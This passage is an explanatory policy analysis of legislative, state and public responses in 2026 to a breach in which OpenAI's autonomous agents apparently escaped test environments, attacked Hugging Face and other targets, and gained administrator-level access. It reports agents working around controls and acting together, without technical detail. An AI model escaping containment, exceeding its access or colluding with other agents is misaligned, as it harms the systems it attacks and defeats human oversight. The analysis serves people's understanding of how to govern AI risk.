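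Another bipartisan bill, introduced in November, would require the National Security Agency to review powerful models before their release. The review might catch a dangerous product, but it too could come after an accident during development.

The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on advanced AI, grew out of a draft from June, so it was not originally a response to the breach. Its Democratic sponsor later began to strengthen it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with wider incident reporting and compulsory audits of AI that helps build its successors. The incidents may have influenced these additions, but so may the 3 November elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress.

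Twenty-six members of the House, including seven Republicans, formed a group on AI safety in November and cited both the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's disclosures, as Smalley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, by LaCasse, describes a group of senators who negotiated a bipartisan bill. People close to the negotiations said the main reason for the bill was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that AI could kill everyone. His warning apparently influenced these senators more than the breach did, although the breach may have made them readier to believe him.

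It is also hard to tell how much the incidents affected public opinion. In a September poll by AP and the research organisation NORC, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but a single poll can't show whether that share rose after July. One exit poll found that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor for 56 percent of voters, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined the two, so many of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills. On election day, voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

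By early December, lawmakers had not agreed on the main ideas for a federal law. Both Soares and someone who expected a strong response within the usual six to ten years would have predicted this, so less than five months without a law is weak evidence for either view.

### State attorneys general

The states moved faster because they could use existing laws. On 24 August, Alabama's Attorney General announced a subpoena over the breach (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and a coalition of 15 states demanded more information from OpenAI. On 16 November, California filed the first state lawsuit over the attacks.

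The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its safeguards. It cites further incidents involving the software library RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation, Australian government websites and OpenAI's own research systems, where agents gained administrator-level access. It also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations. According to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, an OpenAI spokesman replied that the company had been open about the problem and that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over something every major laboratory had found.

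The fines would probably matter less than a court order. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of OpenAI's two named entities, the fines would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court could count far more violations, such as one for each customer misled. But an order that set conditions for testing would directly address the cause of the July breach, which neither the Kill Switch Act nor a review before release would do.

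The table separates responses to an incident from measures that were already under way, and voluntary measures from binding ones.

| Response in 2026 | Did an incident prompt it? | Is it binding? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive order on early access to models, June | No | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | Yes | Only if Congress passes it |
| Alabama's subpoena, August | Yes | Yes, but only for information |
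| OpenAI's disclosure framework, September | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's second training pause, September | Yes | No |
| White House accord, September | Perhaps partly | No |
| FTC investigation, confirmed in September | No, it began earlier | It could lead to binding orders |
| California's lawsuit, November | Yes | Only if the court grants an order |

None of the incident responses in the table set a binding limit on how companies develop AI. The lawsuit could be the first to produce one. Outside the United States, the leaders of Finland and Norway called in September for compulsory tests and a ban on selling systems that fail them, but this too was only a proposal.

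### Whether forecasts moved

If the incidents revealed something important, forecasts of AI risk should have changed, but the published forecasts can't show whether they did. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey on major risks from AI closed a month before the breach, so it provides only a baseline.

Several prominent people have estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe, but not for the same question before and after July. Evan Hubinger, who now works at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent in his reply to Coxon's resignation. In 2025, Amodei estimated a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly." In his newer warning about a takeover of the internet, he forecast what agents will be able to do, not how likely a catastrophe is.

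Experts may have had little reason to change their forecasts. Those in the institute's survey already considered cyberattacks a likely cause of a major harm event, and the breach did far too little damage to count as one. Someone who already expected agents to escape test environments eventually would have learned mainly that it had happened by July 2026 and that OpenAI was slow to notice.

A reader commenting on Soares's post mentioned a prediction market that gave a 7 percent chance that a prominent event would lead mainstream AI researchers to take the risk more seriously by 2028. The resignation, the employees' warning and the training pauses make that older forecast look too low. But people at OpenAI and Anthropic were already more worried than most, so their reaction doesn't show that researchers elsewhere changed their minds.

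### How the July breach meets the eight conditions

| Condition | Did the breach meet it? | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It happens | Yes | Both companies confirmed it |
| Early enough | Unclear | Nobody knows when it will be too late to respond |
| Visceral | Mostly not | It caused no deaths and little visible disruption |
| Sudden | Partly | The attack took days, but the details emerged over months |
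| Unexpected | Partly | It surprised the public more than specialists |
| Attributed to AI | Yes | OpenAI named its own models |
| Backlash against AI development | Partly | Some people called for a halt, others for better safeguards |
| A suitable policy is ready | Partly | Bills appeared quickly, but some would not have covered the breach |

The breach was easier to attribute than most cyberattacks would be. Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible even before OpenAI came forward, and independent investigators then examined the agents' messages. But officials can also wrongly suspect AI. When Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration had computer failures in November, the Homeland Security Secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be the cause. Investigations pointed to a network-capacity problem, a software bug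 and the installation of a router. If officials blame AI for ordinary failures too often, people may stop believing them when AI is responsible.

The size of the reaction is more surprising because most people never felt the breach. The breach still led to subpoenas, a lawsuit, a halt to some training and several bills. If Soares meant that institutions would hardly react at all, he was too pessimistic. He may still be right that they won't do anything strong enough to prevent a catastrophe, but 2026 provides much less evidence on that question.

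The researchers thought a cyberattack was most likely to fail their backlash condition, because people would want more AI to defend themselves. There are signs of this demand. OpenAI has since given selected customers access to a model called GPT-6 Cyber, after the model found 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. But a new group called Irreplaceable has begun a campaign with a budget in the millions to halt all development of the most advanced AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

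The breach also tests the claim that only people who already fear AI will treat a near miss as a warning. OpenAI saw it as evidence that capable agents could now work around controls and act together. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, dismissed what he called "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. He could demand safer tests without accepting OpenAI's interpretation. People who disagree about superintelligence can therefore support many of the same precautions. But Bonta's interpretation gives no reason to support a halt, the response favored in the paper that set out the eight conditions.
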